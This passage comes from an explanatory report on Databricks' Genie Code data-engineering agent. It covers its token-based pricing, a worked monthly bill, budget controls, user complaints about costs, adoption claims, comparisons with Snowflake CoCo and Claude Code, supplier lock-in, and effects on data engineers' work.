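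Service principals, the non-human accounts that companies often use for automated jobs, get no free allowance. Running an overnight agent through a service principal with limited permissions is sensible for safety, but the company then pays for every run.

Long chats are expensive because Genie Code sends the whole conversation to the model again with each new message. If every message and its answer add 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the twentieth message sends 40,000, bringing the chat's total to 420,000. The total would be 40,000 if each message were sent in a separate chat. Caching reduces the difference in cost. In Microsoft's price list, the rate for text that Claude Opus 4.5 has recently processed is a tenth of the normal input rate. Even so, Databricks' *Genie consumption guide* calls starting a new chat for each task the most effective way to save.

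The guide also recommends naming tables with @, describing them in Unity Catalog and disconnecting unused MCP servers. These steps reduce what the agent has to read or look for. For simple tasks, the guide suggests the Low effort setting, which uses a faster and cheaper model. Autocomplete and Quick Fix don't count against the allowance.

### A worked monthly bill

Nobody can calculate the price of a Genie Code task in advance from the published rates. Microsoft lists DBUs per million tokens for many models but has no entry for Genie Code, and Databricks doesn't disclose which models the agent uses. The best substitute is the average from Databricks' July test, $0.55 per task.

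Suppose an engineer in the eastern United States gives Genie Code ten tasks a day for 20 working days, and the queries keep a very small SQL warehouse (the machines that run SQL) busy for an extra 20 hours. Microsoft lists this size at 4 Databricks Units (DBUs) an hour. At an assumed $0.70 per DBU for serverless SQL, the warehouse costs $2.80 an hour, or $56 for the 20 hours.

| | January 2027 | February 2027 |
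|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks at $0.55 | $110.00 | $110.00 |
| Free allowance | −$10.50 | −$10.50 |
| 25% discount | −$24.88 | None |
| 20 hours of computing | $56.00 | $56.00 |
| **Total** | **$130.62** | **$155.50** |

The free allowance covers about 19 average tasks, so this engineer uses it up on the second day. Someone who asks one small question a day may never pay for the models.

The calculation assumes that $0.55 is the price before the discount and covers only model usage. If Databricks' estimate already includes the discount, the January bill would be $27.50 higher, and if it includes computing, the table counts some of the computing cost twice. Computing costs also vary by company. Using a warehouse that already runs all day for other people may add no cost, while a query over a huge table on a large warehouse could cost more than everything else on this bill.

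### Budgets and surprises

Account administrators can set a shared monthly budget for a group of users, and daily and monthly limits for each user. When spending reaches a limit, Databricks can send an email, notify another program or block further paid use. Blocked users can still use any free allowance they have left.

A shared budget can cut people off before they reach their individual limits. Suppose 60 engineers have a limit of $100 each and share a budget of $5,000. The shared budget runs out when they have spent an average of about $83 each. If it is set to block usage, everybody has to stop, including people who have spent almost nothing. Databricks' *Manage budgets and cost controls for Genie* therefore advises blocking only at the individual limits. The consumption guide gives the same advice in one place but suggests blocking at 100% of the shared budget in another.

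A block also stops the user's scheduled tasks. For example, an engineer who uses up a monthly budget by the 20th gets no scheduled morning summaries until the first of the next month.

Spending can exceed a budget because Databricks enforces it using an estimate and lets requests that are already running finish. Budgets also exclude computing resources, which account for $56 of the engineer's bill. One budget covers all Genie products, so engineers may reach their limits sooner once the free period for Genie One ends in February.

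The consumption guide reports that a small fraction of users account for most of the spending at the customers Databricks has observed. It recommends watching a team for 30 days before setting individual limits. A limit based on the average user would mostly stop the few people who use the agent heavily, who may also get the most from it.

Users complained about costs they couldn't predict or trace. In the thread *I looked into Genie Code costs in Databricks*, protmaks found that simple code edits cost almost nothing, but saw costs of $1.50 to $2 an hour when the agent ran code on a cluster. protmaks couldn't tell from the bill which of these costs came from Genie Code. In the same thread, DoTA complained that the agent sometimes got into a "weird loop" on complex tasks and wasted money. Databricks' guide also lists "circling without convergence" among the common causes of high consumption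 and advises users to stop the agent when it happens.

The largest sums are harder to interpret. In *Genie gave me a surprise gift*, ChineseHunk reported spending about $100 in three or four days after the price change. But this user worked with Genie Spaces and Agents, so Databricks may since have cancelled most of the model charges. -werners- replied that more than €50 in a single day was possible "without doing crazy stuff", but didn't name the product. At the average from the July test, €50 would pay for roughly a hundred tasks. Either -werners- ran unusually long tasks, or ordinary work can cost far more than the tasks in the test did.

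### How many people use it

Databricks says that 90% of its customers use Genie products. This figure covers the whole Genie family, so it could include companies that use Genie Agents but not Genie Code. It also counts customers rather than individual users, so a bank with 5,000 Databricks users may count even if only one of them uses a Genie product.

In April, Brahmareddy wrote in *Databricks Genie Code One Month In* that, according to Databricks, Genie Code was writing more code on the platform than people were. If so, the agent was in heavy use within weeks of its launch, though it had inherited the old Assistant's users. But Brahmareddy doesn't explain what Databricks counted. If the company counted every line generated, an agent that wrote a 100-line query, got an error and wrote the query again would add 200 lines to the total, though the user would keep at most 100.

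Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi put the annualised revenue of the company's AI products at $1.7 billion in June, up from $1.4 billion in February, according to 智东西's Chinese-language report *千亿美元估值AI独角兽营收创新高！ARR暴涨80%，AI产品年入115亿* (2026). That total covers many products, and Databricks hadn't yet started charging for Genie Code's model usage, so it doesn't measure how much customers use Genie Code.

### What customers and users report

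The customer accounts come from Databricks' own announcements, so they are likely to be favorable. Bernie Graham, vice-president of data engineering at the American audio company SiriusXM, said in Databricks' launch release that Genie Code helps with notebooks, complex SQL, relationships between tables and debugging pipelines. The June announcement by Powell and colleagues also described a Bosch consultant who has more than 15 conversations a day with Genie Code and a Danfoss engineer whose team went from raw data to a live model.

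Danfoss's account is the most informative of the three because it describes a finished result. SiriusXM describes a range of uses, and Bosch's account shows that at least one person relies on the agent all day. None gives the time the work took before and after adopting the agent, the number of errors people had to correct, or the cost.

Brahmareddy, a data engineer who posts on Databricks' forum, was also enthusiastic but more specific about the limits. In Brahmareddy's experiments, Genie Code did well where tables had clear descriptions and documented keys, and struggled where the catalog was messy. People still had to supply the business logic, handle unusual cases and check the result. But Brahmareddy also credits Genie Code with catching pipeline failures in the background, a feature customers couldn't yet use in April, so at least part of the post repeats the launch announcement instead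 of describing experience.

### Agents from other data platforms

Snowflake, Databricks' closest rival, has a similar agent called CoCo, formerly Cortex Code. Google has agents for data engineering and data science in BigQuery, its data warehouse, and Microsoft has Copilot and data agents in Fabric, its analytics platform.

Snowflake and Databricks each build their agent around the platform they sell. Atrium's *Snowflake CoCo (CoCo) vs. Databricks Genie Code*, a comparison by a consultancy that favours Snowflake, describes CoCo as a tool for faster development inside the Snowflake ecosystem. It covers where each assistant fits without naming a winner, and describes CoCo as valuable for teams already invested in Snowflake. Verdantix's *Databricks Bets On AI Agents For Autonomous Data Engineering With Genie Code* (2026) describes Genie Code as automating work within Databricks' platform.

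Most companies will therefore choose the agent on the platform that already holds their data. Moving hundreds of pipelines to get a better assistant would rarely be worth the trouble. A company that keeps sales data in Snowflake and sensor data in Databricks has more choice. It could use both agents, each with its own permissions, instructions and bill, or one general agent that connects to both platforms. Databricks' July test doesn't help companies choose between the platforms' agents, because it compared Genie Code with three coding agents from AI labs.

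### General coding agents connected to Databricks

General coding agents compete more directly, because a company can use one without moving any data. Claude Code is a good example, since Databricks supports connecting it to its platform.

| | Genie Code | Claude Code connected to Databricks |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In the Databricks workspace or on the command line | Usually on the developer's computer |
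| Context at the start | The open notebook or file, recent activity and Unity Catalog metadata | The project's files, plus whatever it requests from Databricks |
| What it can change | Databricks assets, and outside tools through connectors | Anything the developer lets it reach, including other data platforms |
| Choice of model | Databricks decides | The user chooses among Anthropic's models |
| Payment for the model | DBUs above the free allowance | A Claude subscription or payment by use |

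An existing Claude subscription can reverse the result of Databricks' July test, in which Genie Code cost about half as much per task as its most accurate rival. Since 30 July, customers have been able to use such a subscription to run Claude Code through Databricks' gateway. For a developer who stays within the subscription's limits, another task in Claude Code adds nothing to the model bill, while the same task in Genie Code adds about $0.55 once the Genie Code allowance is used up. Both agents still use Databricks' computing resources, and an agent that searches inefficiently will use more of them.

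In June, Ghodsi said that Databricks' agents were meant to work alongside products such as Claude Code, not replace them, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *Databricks推出通用AI智能体 押注企业级AI应用市场* (2026). He expects agents to specialise, with Databricks concentrating on data. This division suits many teams. An engineer might use Claude Code for the payment software and Genie Code for the tables that record the payments. It is less clear which agent should do a job that involves both, such as renaming a field in the software and in every table that uses it. A general agent can edit both, but Genie Code has access to the data lineage from the start.

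### Dependence on one supplier

Genie Code's integration with Databricks helps it find the right table but also makes the platform harder to leave. SQL and Python files in Git can move to another platform with some rewriting, and other agents can read the same skills and `AGENTS.md` files. The query history, inferred business definitions and each user's saved memories are harder to move, so a company that switched would lose much of what made the agent good at choosing tables. The migration tools described earlier don't help with leaving, since they bring pipelines into Databricks.

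Databricks also controls the price. Within a year of launch, Genie Code will have gone from free to discounted to full price. Both ChineseHunk and DoTA wanted to choose cheaper models, but Genie Code offers only two effort settings. According to 智东西, Ghodsi also said in June that agent use was raising revenue but would lower the company's gross margin because of the computing it requires. This gives Databricks a reason to raise prices or send more tasks to cheaper models. Customers would see a price rise on their bills, but they might notice a change of model only when the answers got worse.

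OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to Databricks and also sell coding agents that compete with Genie Code. Databricks uses several models, which gives it some protection if one supplier raises prices. Customers benefit from that without having to manage the contracts.

If nearly all of a company's data is in Databricks, using Genie Code adds little to its existing dependence on Databricks. A company with several platforms has more to lose by depending on Genie Code. Either company would benefit from keeping definitions and procedures in ordinary files as well as in Databricks, and from connecting a second agent long enough to run twenty real tasks through both agents. This costs little and would show the company what it would give up by switching.

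### Data engineers' work and jobs

Evidence on how data engineers' work is changing comes mostly from individual accounts. Brahmareddy reports that less of the work is now writing routine transformations, repairing failures and answering colleagues' queries, and more of it is designing data models, maintaining the descriptions that agents rely on and deciding what a good result looks like. Brahmareddy thinks data engineers are no less important as a result. The post gives one person's view after a month and includes no figures for hours or staffing.

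Databricks' claim about the share of code doesn't measure labour either. Suppose a team still writes 1,000 lines a week, as it did before, and Genie Code adds another 1,500. The agent writes 60% of the code, but nobody has less to do, and somebody has to check the extra lines. If the agent instead wrote 600 of another team's usual 1,000 lines, its share would also be 60%, but it could save real time.

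Ghodsi, whose company sells the agents, predicted in March that agents will do the work while people guide them, but he didn't say how many people would be needed to guide them. Employers could learn more from their own records of how long a typical pipeline takes from request to release, how often it fails in the following three months, and whether the team hires a replacement when an engineer leaves.
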